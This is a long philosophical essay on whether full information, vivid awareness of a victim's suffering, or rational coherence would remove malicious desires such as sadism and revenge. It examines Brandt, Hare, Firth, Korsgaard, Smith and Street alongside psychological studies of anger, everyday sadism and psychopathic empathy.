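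Brandt similarly conceded that cognitive psychotherapy may fail to make a selfish person benevolent, since it can remove associations but need not create concern for others where none existed. Piper thinks it could even make a kind person less benevolent. A kind woman who believes that all human beings are naturally entitled to happiness might study the facts about people closely, come to think less of them, and decide that only a few, including herself, deserve to be happy. Piper offers this only as a possibility, and whether it would happen is a question for psychology, but Brandt's definition doesn't rule it out.

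These results affect Brandt's larger theory, in which he wanted to replace the word "good" with "rationally desired" and argued that a fully rational and benevolent person would support a broadly utilitarian moral system. Piper replies that anyone who already wants to maximize happiness will obviously choose the system that maximizes it. The choice comes from the person's benevolence, which the psychotherapy only leaves in place. A malicious person whose desires had survived the same psychotherapy would have no comparable reason to choose that system, though he might accept it for his own protection.

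### Whether survival deserves the name "rational"

Piper distinguishes two readings of a test like Brandt's. On the first, well-informed people keep a desire because they can see that it is rational, so its survival is a sign of its rationality. On the second, a desire counts as rational simply because it survives. Brandt takes the second view, so a desire's standing depends on whether it happens to survive in a particular person's mind, whatever it is a desire for. The two sadists differ in this respect because of their histories, not because of anything they could say in defence of cruelty.

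According to Sennett, Brandt replies that calling a desire rational means only that it isn't irrational to have, not that it would be irrational to lack. Sennett answers that this assumes every desire is either rational or irrational. He suggests a third category for desires that facts would leave unchanged, while facts would weaken or remove irrational desires and create or strengthen rational ones. This seems more natural for a craving that no information affects, but because the vivid images strengthened the second sadist's desire, it would count as rational in a fuller sense than Brandt's.

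Piper also objects to Brandt's account of relevance, on which information that doesn't affect a desire is by definition irrelevant to it. Suppose a drinker who wants oblivion reads in a medical journal what alcohol does to the liver, but still wants oblivion as much as ever. On Brandt's view, the article has no bearing on whether his desire is rational. Similarly, if the sadist learns that his victim has small children and feels no different, nobody can accuse him of overlooking a relevant fact.

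Piper calls this circular, which seems too harsh. Brandt can identify the relevant facts by their effects on desire, much as a doctor can identify an allergen by watching for a rash. Her objection is stronger if it is that the test demands too little. Most people would say that the children matter to whether the man should want to hurt their parent, and that he is wrong not to care. Brandt can't say this without judging what ought to move people, and he designed his test to work without such judgments.

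The opposite worry is that the test is too strict. People learn almost all their desires through some accidental association, and they could always dwell on the accident. Piper describes someone who craves condensed milk because he associated it with being looked after as a baby. If he reminds himself that milk and care are different things, he might lose the craving. Brandt saw that the same treatment could threaten "a liking for Christmas carols, affection for one's mother" and even the desire for one's own happiness. If all of these desires failed the test, malice would fail too, but only because nearly every desire would.

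Brandt answers that a desire is irrational "only to the extent that repeated self-stimulations would actually diminish it", not merely because it could conceivably fade. Piper replies that "would" already refers to an imagined situation, so Brandt has not really distinguished what could conceivably happen from what would actually happen. This part of her reply is unconvincing, because a sugar lump that has never touched water would actually dissolve in it and a glass marble would not, though we can imagine either dissolving.

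Her argument about what anyone can know is stronger. If a desire's rationality depends on what repetition actually does to it, Brandt needs evidence before he can say which desires are rational. Until then, neither he nor anyone else can say that benevolence will pass the test or that malice will fail it. Brandt's answer also makes irrationality a matter of degree. If the sessions reduced the strength of the first avenger's wish from 80 to 50, then the lost 30 points were irrational and the remaining 50 were not.

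Norman Daniels argued in 1983 that the test is too weak because it leaves many plainly mistaken desires in place. Sennett reports that Daniels noticed Brandt will not let an expert, a drug or a programme of rewards remove the desires that resist facts. Stronger methods could be reserved for clearly mistaken desires, but people disagree about whether malicious desires are among them. Someone who sends a sadist for stronger treatment because his desire is malicious has already assumed that the desire is mistaken, which is what the test was supposed to determine.

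### One fact in several forms

Velleman sees a problem with the instruction to represent facts vividly, because the same fact may affect people differently depending on whether they take it in through a sentence, a picture or a story. A surgeon's report, a film shot over the attacker's shoulder and the victim's diary could all represent the same beating accurately. The second sadist might find the report dull and the film delightful, and the diary might disturb him or please him most. If "ideally vivid" does not specify which version to use, the test has no single result for him. Choosing the diary because it is most likely to make him kinder would let our own values determine the result.

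Allan Gibbard made a related objection in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990). Someone who vividly pictured what was going on inside his companions' digestive systems might lose all desire to eat with them. Only true facts would have changed his desire, but it seems absurd to conclude that the desire was irrational. Brandt could reply that the disgust would wear off, and perhaps it would, but the example still shows that a vivid fact can destroy a desire without revealing anything wrong with it. In the same way, someone who sympathizes with accident victims could lose the wish to help them after too many vivid pictures of their wounds.

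### Extinction can be undone

Brandt borrowed his psychology from the learning theory of his time, which Daniels suspected was only a fragment of an adequate theory. Later research on extinction supports the suspicion. In a typical experiment, a rat learns that a tone comes before a shock and freezes when it hears the tone. The experimenter then plays the tone without the shock until the rat stops freezing. In *Context and Behavioral Processes in Extinction* (2004), the psychologist Mark Bouton reviews several ways in which the fear can return. It can come back after some time has passed, after a few shocks without the tone, or when the rat leaves the box where extinction took place, especially if it returns to the box where it first learned the fear. Bouton concludes that extinction teaches the animal something new, which competes with the original learning rather than erasing it. This new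 learning depends heavily on the setting.

If human hatred behaves at all like a rat's fear of a tone, a malicious want may disappear during the sessions and return afterwards. The thirty-year hater might go over the truth about the well repeatedly in a quiet room and feel no hatred, then hate the families again when he walks into the market where he used to quarrel with them. In the first section's terms, his want would be neither permanently removed nor unchanged. But hating one's neighbours is very different from fearing a tone, and people can use facts they learned in one place when they are in another, which rats can't.

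Brandt could say that his definition concerns only whether the hatred survives while the man is vividly aware of the facts, and in the quiet room it did not. That saves the definition, but the absence of hatred in the idealized man may then be little evidence that the real man has lost it. Brandt also allowed from the start that his psychological generalizations might need correction, and he hoped his book would at least show how to apply future theories to ethics.

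### Dwelling on a wrong

For the avenger, the more pressing question is whether repeated vivid thought would weaken her wish at all. Bushman (2002), in *Does Venting Anger Feed or Extinguish the Flame?*, studied a similar question with 300 men and 300 women, all students. Each wrote a paragraph on abortion and got it back with terrible marks and a comment calling it one of the worst essays the reader had seen. The supposed reader, another student, did not exist.

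Bushman then divided the students into three equal groups. Those in the rumination group hit a punching bag for as long as they liked while thinking about the person who had insulted them and looking at a photograph that supposedly showed that person. Those in the distraction group also hit the bag, but thought about getting fit and looked at a photograph of someone exercising. The control group sat quietly for two minutes. All the students then rated their anger on a scale from 15 to 75 and played a game in which they could blast the insulter with loud noise through headphones. Half of them played the game first.

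| Group | Anger | Aggression (standardized) |
|---|---|---|
| Rumination | 29.78 | 0.21 |
| Distraction | 27.32 | 0.01 |
| Control | 26.25 | −0.21 |

The students who thought about the insulter were angrier than the other two groups, and more aggressive than the students who sat quietly. One man who thought about the insulter became so angry that he punched a hole in the laboratory wall. The effects were fairly small, with a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations between the students who thought about the insulter and those who sat quietly.

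The control group neither hit anything nor had instructions to think about the insulter, so that comparison mixes the effects of hitting and rumination. The fairer comparison for Brandt's purposes is between the two groups that hit the bag. Between these groups, rumination raised anger by about 0.2 of a standard deviation, but the difference in aggression was not statistically significant. Bushman also cites an experiment by Rusting and Nolen-Hoeksema in which nobody hit anything. Students imagined that a professor had treated them unfairly, and those who then wrote about their feelings for twenty minutes ended up angrier than those who wrote about topics such as the layout of the local post office.

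Neither experiment used Brandt's procedure. He wants people to go over all the relevant facts, but someone who broods over an insult usually goes over the same few and attends mostly to her own mood. The experiments also measured anger within minutes, which is weak evidence about a wish that has lasted for years. They do count against the assumption that vivid attention to a wrong tends to wear out the desire to avenge it.

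Later work suggests that anger depends partly on how a person thinks about a provocation. In *Flies on the Wall Are Less Aggressive* (2012), Mischkowski, Kross and Bushman provoked students, then asked some to replay the event through their own eyes and others to watch it as a distant onlooker. Those who took the onlooker's view felt less angry and behaved less aggressively. Both groups were thinking about the same event, so Velleman's problem arises again. The first-person view, which left students angrier, is arguably the more vivid.

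Kjærvik and Bushman (2024) later combined 154 studies, with more than 10,000 participants, on ways of managing anger. Activities that calm the body, such as relaxation and meditation, reduced anger and aggression, whereas activities that excite it, such as jogging, had almost no effect on average. Brandt excludes artificially induced relaxation from his procedure, so if the avenger's wish faded because she had learned to relax, he could not credit facts and logic. Sennett had already pointed out that many successful therapies present patients with facts while they are relaxed, perhaps because calm people take in facts more easily. The success of those therapies is therefore poor evidence that the facts alone would have worked.

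## Knowing what the victim's suffering is like

A film of a beating can be accurate in every detail and still leave the viewer ignorant of how the beating felt. Many people think that this knowledge would remove malice that other facts can't, because a torturer who fully grasped what his victim was going through could not want it to continue. If they are right, complete information would remove malice even from the sadist and the avenger, who have made no mistake about what their victims did.

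Psychologists have some evidence for a milder version of this claim. *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy* (Decety, Chen and colleagues, 2013) cites a large body of research in which healthy people who imagine another person's feelings become more concerned about that person. But feeling sorry for a stranger in trouble is easy, and the strong claim also has to hold for someone who wants the other person to suffer.

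### Firth's ideal observer

In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), the American philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that an act is wrong if an *ideal observer*, an imaginary being with certain perfections, would disapprove of it. One of these perfections is a complete grasp of other people's experience. The observer's reactions determine what is right rather than what is good for someone, and unlike Sidgwick's or Brandt's informed chooser, it isn't an improved version of any actual person. But Firth lists its features separately, so we can ask how each one would affect a malicious desire.

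Firth's observer knows every non-moral fact. Firth leaves out moral facts because it would be circular to define wrongness by the reactions of someone who already knew what was wrong. The observer is also *omnipercipient*, meaning it can vividly imagine all these facts at once, including how each person's pain feels. It is *disinterested* and *dispassionate*, so it has no desires or emotions directed at particular people or things. Firth counts a desire as particular if nobody could state its object without using a name or a word like "I" or "here". The observer is also consistent and is otherwise a normal human being.

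Knowing the facts removes hatred that rests on false beliefs. The avenger already has her facts right, and she might still want her enemy's pain after imagining it vividly. But the observer can't share her desire, because she wants this man to suffer for what he did to *her*, and Firth does not let the observer have desires of that form.

The sadist's desire need not refer to anyone in particular. If he simply wants people to suffer, an observer could want the same thing and still be impartial. If he insists on hurting them himself, Firth's rule excludes his desire because it refers to him, but the rule would allow the desire of the spectator whom Piper calls spiteful. It would also allow the fanatic's desire, since he wants heretics to suffer whoever they are, even if one is his own brother.

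Only the requirement that the observer be otherwise normal could rule out these two desires. A normal person who vividly imagined everyone's pain would presumably be horrified, but normal people already have some sympathy. Someone who had none might imagine the pain just as vividly and not be horrified. In a period when most people thought heretics should burn, the requirement might not have excluded the fanatic either.

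Some later versions of the theory exclude malice more directly. The observer in Kawall's (2004) *Moral Response-Dependence, Ideal Observers, and the Motive of Duty* is virtuous as well as fully informed and unimpaired. Kawall remarks that nobody wants Hitler's approval, moral or otherwise. Kawall's observer would certainly reject cruelty, but we can't infer from this how information would affect a cruel person.

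### Hare's argument from the victim's position

R. M. Hare, who taught philosophy at Oxford, tried to reach a humane conclusion without assuming that anyone has a humane character. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), he argued from what it is to know that someone is suffering and from the meaning of the word "ought". Applied to the sadist, his argument runs as follows:

1. To know fully what his victim's suffering is like, the sadist must represent it to himself as it is for the victim, including how much the victim wants it to stop.
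2. Anyone who does this acquires an equally strong preference that the same thing should not happen to himself if he were in the victim's position, with the victim's preferences.
3. Moral judgments are universal. If the sadist judges that he ought to hurt the victim, he must accept that anyone ought to do the same in an exactly similar situation, including one in which he is the victim.
4. He can therefore make this judgment only if, all things considered, he prefers that people act on it whichever position he occupies.
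5. He now has a preference about each position that is as strong as the preference of the person in it, so he must weigh them all together.

The sadist would obviously want the pain to stop if he were the victim. In step 2, Hare makes the stronger claim that the sadist can't fully know this without wanting, *now*, that the pain should stop if he were ever in that position. Because step 2 includes the words "with the victim's preferences", a tough man can't reply that he wouldn't much mind a whipping.

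Suppose the sadist would gain 3 units from whipping a man who would lose 10. Once he is fully informed, he has a preference of strength 3 for whipping the man and a preference of strength 10 against being whipped in the man's place. Together these come to 3 − 10 = −7, so he can't accept that he ought to whip him.

The argument leaves his malicious want in place and shows only that it is outweighed. The want still contributes 3 units to the sum, and he would be miscalculating if he left them out. Additional sadists can therefore reverse the result. If several of them would each gain 3 units from seeing the same whipping, each must take on the preferences of all the others as well as the victim's.

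| Number of sadists | Their total gain | Victim's loss | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 10 | −7 |
| 3 | 9 | 10 | −1 |
| 4 | 12 | 10 | +2 |
| 10 | 30 | 10 | +20 |

With four sadists, Hare's reasoning favours the whipping. The victim suffers exactly as much as before, and everyone understands his suffering equally well. Harsanyi avoided this result by excluding malicious preferences, but Hare weighs preferences by their strength, whatever they are for.

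Hare discusses a similar case, the crowds at the Roman games, and answers that the authorities should have put on chariot races or football matches, which would have been just as exciting and less atrocious. If football gave each of the four sadists 3 units, the total would be 12, against 2 for the whipping. But the sadist in the first section would turn down a harmless imitation of suffering, so suppose football is worth only 1 unit to each sadist. With four sadists, football still gives the higher total, 4 units against 2, but with six the whipping does, 8 units against 6. A harmless substitute therefore raises the number of sadists needed to justify the cruelty, but a large enough crowd still justifies it.

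He also has a more general defence, based on his distinction between two levels of moral thinking. *Richard M Hare*, an introduction to his work, traces the distinction back to his earlier book *Freedom and Reason* (1963). In everyday life, Hare thought, people should follow simple, firm principles, such as a rule against cruelty, because they lack time and information and tend to favour themselves. Only a fully informed and impartial thinker could safely weigh everyone's preferences case by case. The everyday principles suit the world as it is, so he did not think a fantastic example could discredit them.

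This is a good reason for real people to keep the rule against cruelty. It doesn't help much with idealization, which is about what a fully informed thinker would want, because Hare has such a thinker decide by adding up everyone's preferences.

### The Nazi who would die for his principle

In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), Hare had already tried to argue with people who persecute others. He imagined telling a Nazi that the Nazi's own parents were Jews. Hare expected that most Nazis would abandon the principle that Jews should be exterminated once they had to apply it to themselves and their families. But one of them might reply that he should be killed too. Hare called such a person a *fanatic*, someone who pursues an ideal regardless of anyone's interests, including his own. Because this Nazi's judgment is universal and he accepts what follows from it, Hare conceded that argument could not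 defeat him, and took comfort in how rare such people are.

By 1981, Hare believed he had an answer. He now treated an ideal as one more preference that others could outweigh. When the Nazi says that he should die too, he is still picturing himself with his Nazi convictions. Step 2 requires him to picture being each Jewish victim, who has no such convictions and wants to live. If his ideal has a strength of 50 and each of a thousand victims wants to live with a strength of 100, he must weigh 50 against 100,000.

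Hare concluded that a fanatic either has not thought clearly about the facts and his victims' preferences, or wants the extermination so intensely that his preference outweighs all of theirs. The second fanatic's preference would prevail under Hare's method, but Hare did not expect to meet anyone like that in the real world.

Fanatics rarely act alone, which is a problem for this answer. Three fanatics whose ideals each have a strength of 50 would outweigh one heretic whose desire to live has a strength of 100, and persecutors usually outnumber heretics. The fanatic may also refuse to have his ideal weighed at all. He thinks that heretics ought to suffer because they deserve it, not because he strongly wants them to, and that their wish to escape counts for no more than a convicted murderer's wish to go free. Hare could insist that the fanatic universalize this judgment about desert too,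 but the fanatic has already shown that he is willing to.

### From "me" to "you"

Even if Hare is right about step 2, the sadist's preferences at that point don't conflict. He wants to whip the other man, and he wants nobody to whip him if he were in the other man's place. A boxer who has been knocked out several times knows what it is like, hopes it never happens again, and still wants to knock out his opponent. In a 1996 article on Hare's argument, Wlodek Rabinowicz and Bertil Strömberg pointed out that a preference about what should happen in an imaginary situation need not conflict with a preference about the real one.

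Hare needs step 3 to bring them into competition. When the sadist says that he *ought* to whip the man, he commits himself to saying that the man ought to whip him if their roles were reversed. His dislike of being whipped counts against whipping the man only once he has made this commitment. From knowledge alone he can conclude that he would hate to be whipped, but he needs universality to conclude that he must not whip someone else. Even then, his conclusion is about what he ought to do, and he may still want to do something else. *Richard M Hare* similarly notes that Hare's arguments rely heavily on universality.

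The sadist can avoid the commitment by not making moral judgments. He can say that he wants to whip the man and has no view about whether he ought to. A consistent Caligula, who cares about torture and not about what he ought to do, would do the same. Hare accepted that this position is logically consistent, but argued that it would usually be imprudent, since people with firm moral principles tend to do better in life. Perhaps they do, but this argument relies on the sadist's interests, not on his understanding of his victim's pain.

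Bernard Williams doubted that understanding a victim's suffering even tends to produce concern for the victim, as Hare wanted it to. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), he observed that a cruel person can have as much insight into other people's feelings as a sympathetic person does. A cruel man notices what his victim feels and enjoys it, which distinguishes cruelty from brutality or indifference, where the victim's feelings go unnoticed. Hare could reply that the cruel man does have the preference his argument requires, which is not to suffer like this if he were in the victim's position. That may be true, but the cruel man can have that preference and still enjoy his victim's suffering.

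The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* says that posterity is unlikely to accept Hare's theory as logically valid, and that he was disappointed to have persuaded so few people. His argument may still describe how a decent person thinks. Someone who already cares about treating like cases alike can be shaken by imagining herself in her victim's place, and doing so might weaken an avenger's wish for revenge if she has a strong sense of fairness.

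### People who enjoy hurting others

Whether real sadists resemble Williams's cruel man is partly an empirical question. Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013), in *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, looked for sadism among ordinary psychology students. In their first study, 71 students chose one of four unpleasant jobs: killing bugs, helping someone else kill them, cleaning dirty toilets or enduring ice water. Those who chose killing had to drop live pill bugs named Muffin, Ike and Tootsie into a modified coffee grinder, which made a crunching sound. A hidden barrier kept the bugs safe.

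About 27 per cent of the students chose to kill, and another 27 per cent chose to help. Students who scored higher on a questionnaire about enjoying other people's pain were more likely to choose killing. Each one-standard-deviation increase in this sadism score roughly doubled the odds, after the researchers adjusted for other traits, gender and fear of bugs. Without the adjustments for gender and fear, the effect was not statistically significant. Among the students with high sadism scores, the killers reported more pleasure afterwards than those who chose another job.

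To study cruelty towards people rather than bugs, the second study had another 71 students play a computer game in which the winner of each round could blast the loser with noise. Their supposed opponent always chose not to blast them. Some students could deliver a blast immediately, but 39 first had to count letters in about a page of nonsense text. The researchers compared sadism with *psychopathy*, a personality disorder that involves callousness and impulsive behaviour. They measured its milder forms by questionnaire.

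| Trait | Correlation with strength of blasts (no work) | Correlation with number of times worked to blast |
|---|---|---|
| Sadism | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Psychopathy | 0.62 | 0.22 (not significant) |

People high in either trait tended to give louder and longer blasts when hurting the opponent was easy. Of the dark traits in the study, only sadism was associated with doing boring work for the chance to hurt him. This is roughly what we would expect if sadists want the harm for its own sake. But when the researchers controlled for the other traits, the link between sadism and work fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.08), so the study gives only modest support for the difference.

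The students with higher sadism scores also blasted their opponent harder than they had first chosen to after learning that he would not fight back. He was innocent and harmless, which a sympathetic person would have taken as a reason to stop. These students may have enjoyed his helplessness, or they may just have felt safe from retaliation.

Buckels and colleagues found that more sadistic people tended to feel much less concern for others (a correlation of −0.56) and were slightly less inclined to take their perspective (−0.24). The second result counts against the idea that sadists are unusually good at understanding their victims, although the questionnaire asked people about their habits and did not test how accurately they read anyone's feelings.

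Carla Harenski and colleagues compared eight sexual offenders who took sexual pleasure in other people's suffering with seven other violent sexual offenders. The sadists rated pictures of people in pain as showing more severe pain than the other offenders did. PsyPost's *Incarcerated men with sexual sadism show distinct anatomical brain traits* adds that a brain region involved in judging what others think and feel became highly active when the sadists saw such pictures. Fifteen offenders are too few to establish much about sadists in general. But these men evidently noticed the pain, and it would be surprising if noticing it more clearly made them stop enjoying it.

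Psychologists distinguish recognizing a feeling from responding to it. *Empathy and mentalization as mediators between childhood maltreatment and social decision-making* calls a response that matches the other person's feeling *affective resonance* and one that clashes with it, such as amusement at seeing someone cry, *affective dissonance*. A sadist must recognize distress to enjoy it, so recognizing it better could give him more to enjoy.

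### Empathy on request

The hopeful claim may still apply to people who understand suffering only from a distance. Perhaps they would lose their taste for cruelty if they felt what their victims feel. Harma Meffert and colleagues tested whether people with psychopathy can feel what others feel, according to the University of Groningen's *People with psychopathy can empathize with others* (2013). They scanned the brains of 18 offenders with psychopathy and 26 other people while they watched films of two hands touching in loving, dismissive, painful or neutral ways. The first time, the participants had no instructions. The second time, they tried to feel what the people in the films felt. Afterwards, a researcher touched the participants' hands in similar ways to find the brain regions that process such experiences.

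Without instructions, the offenders showed less activity than the other participants in brain regions that process movement, emotion and touch. When the researchers asked them to empathize, most of the difference disappeared. The researchers concluded that people with psychopathy can empathize but don't do it automatically. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals*, a review of such research, calls this interpretation somewhat speculative because the only evidence is brain activity. The study also didn't measure whether anyone became less willing to hurt people.

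Later studies found a similar effect of instructions. In Shane and Groat (2018), *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy*, 67 offenders on probation or parole looked at unpleasant and neutral pictures. The 15 with the highest psychopathy scores showed less emotional brain activity than the others when they just watched, but their activity rose when the researchers told them to intensify their emotions. The pictures could have aroused fear or disgust as easily as concern for a victim. Shane and Groat also warn that the offenders in the earlier studies may have worked out what another person felt without sharing the feeling.

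Decety and colleagues came closer to Hare's question. They showed 121 male prisoners pictures of everyday injuries, such as a finger caught in a door, and asked them to imagine the injury happening to themselves or to someone else. The 37 men with high psychopathy scores responded typically when they imagined the pain as their own, but atypically when they imagined it as someone else's. Among these men, the most callous had a stronger response in the ventral striatum, a brain region that neuroscientists associate with reward, when they imagined someone else in pain.

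Hare's step 2 requires imagining having another person's preferences, which these men did not have to do. But their results fit the gap in his argument, because a man can respond normally to the thought of his own crushed finger and abnormally to the thought of someone else's. This does not show that he enjoys the other person's pain, since the same region can respond to things that are merely striking. Strong activity in the usual "empathy" regions does not show that someone is sorry, either. *Brain Basis of Psychopathy in Criminal Offenders and General Population* reports that violent scenes produced heightened activity in several of these regions in psychopathic offenders, who might have been distressed, excited or just paying close attention.

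Psychopathy is also a poor stand-in for malice, since Buckels and colleagues describe psychopaths' reasons for hurting people as largely instrumental. If deliberate empathy made a psychopath gentler, it would mainly do so by making him less indifferent to other people's feelings. It might do less for an avenger, who already cares what her enemy feels. She wants him to suffer a certain amount, and if she knew exactly what he felt, she would know whether he had suffered that much yet. She may stop if he has, because she has what she wanted, but if he is suffering less than she thought, she has a reason to continue.

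## Whether a coherent person can be malicious

Hare's sadist knew what his victim felt, but he stopped only when Hare also required him to judge like cases alike. Consistency may therefore remove malice where facts and imagination can't. A person is *coherent* to the extent that their desires, values and beliefs don't conflict, and most versions of idealization require some coherence.

Becoming more coherent changes some people's minds. *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity* (Hopster 2017) describes a diner, Laura, who believes that nobody should order endangered species and knows that bluefin tuna is endangered, but orders it anyway because she doesn't connect the two. When she thinks harder, she sees that she was wrong by her own standards. A father who enjoys thrashing his son for tormenting the cat might notice in the same way that he is doing what he condemns. But Laura already cared about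 endangered species, and the father already condemned cruelty. Someone without these values could act as they did without being inconsistent.

### Gibbard's Caligula

In *Morality as consistency in living*, a reply to the American philosopher Christine Korsgaard, Gibbard (1999) imagined a person who aims at other people's suffering and makes no mistake of fact or logic. He called this person an ideally coherent Caligula, after the Roman emperor.

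Caligula doesn't seem to break the rules of coherence. *Two Essays on Constructivism* (Sankaran 2014) lists several that the philosopher Sharon Street thinks everyone must follow to make judgments about reasons at all. If I think I have conclusive reason to do something, I can't knowingly deny that I have a reason to take the necessary means. I can't think that a fact both is and isn't a reason for the same act. And if I think that only one kind of fact gives me reasons, I can't knowingly treat another kind as a reason too. Caligula builds the dungeons his plans require, never doubts that a scream is a reason to continue, and values money only as a means of paying his torturers.

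Moral realists, who believe that moral truths hold whatever anyone thinks or feels, can accept that a coherent man could want to torture people, and say that he is wrong. Followers of Hume can also accept this, and some add that he would have good reason to torture. Those who deny that such a man is possible are mostly rationalists, such as Korsgaard and Michael Smith, so the hope that coherence alone removes malice depends on arguments like theirs.

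### Korsgaard on valuing humanity

In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Korsgaard argued that anyone who values anything must value humanity, by which she meant the capacity to reflect on one's desires and choose one's ends. In outline, her argument is:

1. A reflective person can ask whether a desire gives her a reason to act, and she needs to endorse some of her desires in order to act at all.
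2. She endorses them in light of some description under which she values herself, such as mother, citizen or craftsman.
3. She could give up any one of these identities but not all of them, because without any she would have no reasons. She needs them because she is human.
4. If she values anything, she must therefore value her own humanity.
5. Reasons are public, so if her humanity gives her reasons, other people's humanity gives her reasons too.
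6. She is therefore committed to valuing everyone's humanity, which rules out torturing people for fun.

Step 5 is the weakest. Korsgaard supported it with Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that there could not be a language that only one person could understand. She concluded that reasons can't be private either. But a chess player can understand her opponent's reason for capturing her queen without having any reason to let him. In the same way, Caligula can understand his victim's reasons for wanting to escape.

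Korsgaard also imagined a victim asking his tormentor how he would like it if someone did this to him. She thought the tormentor could carry on, but not just as before, because he can't hear the words as mere noise. That seems true of most people. Caligula also understands the words, but he takes them as evidence that the torture is working.

Beyleveld shares Korsgaard's aim, but in *Korsgaard v Gewirth on Universalisation* he calls her appeal to Wittgenstein misdirected and unnecessary, and defends Alan Gewirth's argument instead. Gewirth held that every agent must regard her own freedom and well-being as necessary goods and therefore claim a right to them. Since she claims this right simply because she is an agent, he argued, she must grant it to every other agent. But Caligula could refuse to claim the right, because he can need his freedom and kill to keep it without thinking that anyone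 owes it to him.

In his comments in Korsgaard's book, G. A. Cohen offered a more human counterexample, a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour that sometimes requires him to do terrible things. Korsgaard granted that the code gives him real obligations of a kind, but thought he would give it up if he kept reflecting until he reached a satisfactory answer. Without step 5, though, it is hard to see why the code could not be that answer. Sommavilla de Souza Barros (2019), in *Constructing Ourselves as Moral Agents*, similarly concludes that Korsgaard's position lacks the arguments it needs.

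### Smith on what rational agents would want

Michael Smith began with how people talk about reasons, not with what each person must value. When two people disagree about whether there is a reason to keep a promise, they usually assume that at least one of them is wrong. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith took this assumption seriously:

1. A person has a reason to do something in certain circumstances if she would want herself to do it there were she fully rational.
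2. Being fully rational means having the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and having desires that are as coherent and unified as possible.
3. If there is a reason for one person to do something, there is a similar reason for everyone in the same circumstances.
4. All fully rational agents would therefore have to want the same things to happen in those circumstances, and we have grounds to expect that they would.
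5. If they would all want Caligula to stop torturing people, he has a reason to stop.

In step 4, the claim that reasons require fully rational agents to agree is separate from the expectation that they would. Smith expected agreement partly because moral argument has helped settle fierce disputes over matters such as slavery. David Sobel replied in *Do the Desires of Rational Agents Converge?* (1999) that Smith had given no adequate reason to expect convergence. The history of slavery provides little reason to expect it, because force settled part of that dispute and the people persuaded by argument could already feel pity. Their agreement is weak evidence about what Caligula would want if he were fully rational, since he starts with different desires.

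Smith accepted that his argument was risky. If fully rational agents would not converge, in his view nobody has any reasons of this kind, and Caligula would have no reason either to torture people or to stop.

On part of Smith's own account, becoming more coherent could make a cruel person worse. Jaffro (2015) explains in *Are moral reasons response-dependent?* that Smith thinks someone who believes she would want something if she were fully rational, and also wants it now, is more coherent than someone who has the belief but lacks the desire. Suppose a sadist is sometimes too tired to enjoy hurting people, but believes that he would want to hurt them today if he were fully rational. Unless that belief is false, he would be more coherent if he acquired the desire.

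Jaffro suspects that morality may already be part of what Smith means by "fully rational". In his example, a man hates his neighbour's garden gnomes and is tempted to tell him so. Fully rational agents would presumably want him to keep quiet, but our explanation of why would appeal to the neighbour's rights, his feelings and the need to get on with him. If being fully rational includes caring about such things, Caligula is not fully rational. But then a requirement of decency excludes him, rather than a requirement of coherence.

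In *The Magic of Constitutivism* (2015) and related papers, Smith tried to get a moral conclusion from the idea of an agent instead:

1. An agent forms beliefs about the world and acts on them to get what it wants. An ideal agent has both capacities, and exercises both, to the highest degree.
2. The two capacities can conflict, as when a man wants so badly to believe that his wife is faithful that he ignores the evidence.
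3. To prevent such conflicts, an ideal agent must strongly want not to interfere with its own use of these capacities, and must want to help ensure that it has them, now and in the future.
4. It would be arbitrary for the agent to want this only for itself, so it must want the same for everyone.
5. What we have reason to do depends on what our ideal counterparts want, so everyone has a reason to help others and not to interfere with them.

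Michael Bukoski, in *A Critique of Smith's Constitutivism* (2016), argued that Smith fails to show that ideal agents must have these desires. Step 4 looks particularly doubtful. If Caligula plans to torture someone tomorrow, he will need good eyesight and a clear mind, but he doesn't need his victim to have either. So he has an ordinary reason to treat his future self differently from other people. Step 3 also looks doubtful, because an agent who had no wish to deceive himself would not need a further desire to stop him from doing so.

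David Enoch objects that even if arguments of this sort show that being an agent commits a person to valuing others, they don't show why anyone should care about being an agent rather than a "shmagent", something very similar that lacks this commitment. A shmagent Caligula could still plan, reason and torture, and he would still want to torture even if we refused to call him an agent.

### Street and the reasons of a cruel man

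Street accepts the conclusion that Korsgaard and Smith try to avoid. She is a *constructivist*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), constructivists deny that normative truths depend on facts independent of what rational agents would agree to under certain conditions. Street calls her version Humean because she doesn't think that practical reasoning has any moral content of its own. Her view implies the following argument about Caligula:

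1. Nothing is a reason independently of what someone values.
2. A person's judgment about her reasons is therefore correct if it withstands scrutiny from all her other judgments about reasons, together with the non-moral facts.
3. This scrutiny applies only formal rules, such as the rule about taking necessary means, and brings in no values from outside.
4. A set of judgments built around cruelty could pass this scrutiny.
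5. An ideally coherent Caligula would therefore have a reason to torture people.

Critics usually attack step 1 by denying the conclusion. Hopster quotes Michael Bratman, who finds it plausible that ordinary thinking supports Gibbard's denial that Caligula has such a reason. Hopster replies that ordinary thinking may be less strict. A 2011 study by Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues found that people were more willing to say two opposed moral judgments could both be right when the judges came from more distant cultures, and most willing when one judge was an alien.

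This evidence is weaker than Hopster needs. He acknowledges that nobody has tested people's reactions to an ideally coherent Caligula, and another study he cites found that people treat some moral questions as far more objective than others. Participants treated the acceptability of early abortion as objective in only 15 per cent of cases, compared with 60 to 85 per cent for robbing a bank to pay for a holiday. The result for torturing people for fun would probably be closer to the figure for robbery. In any case, surveys about how people use moral language can't settle whether a coherent Caligula is possible, a question on which Street and Gibbard agree.

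Sommavilla de Souza Barros also defends Street's view against the Caligula case, using a theory in the philosophy of language called non-indexical contextualism. On this theory, when Caligula says that he ought to torture the prisoner and I say that he ought not to, we disagree about the same claim, even though each of us may be right relative to our own values. That would explain why the disagreement feels real, but it would not give Caligula any reason to change his mind.

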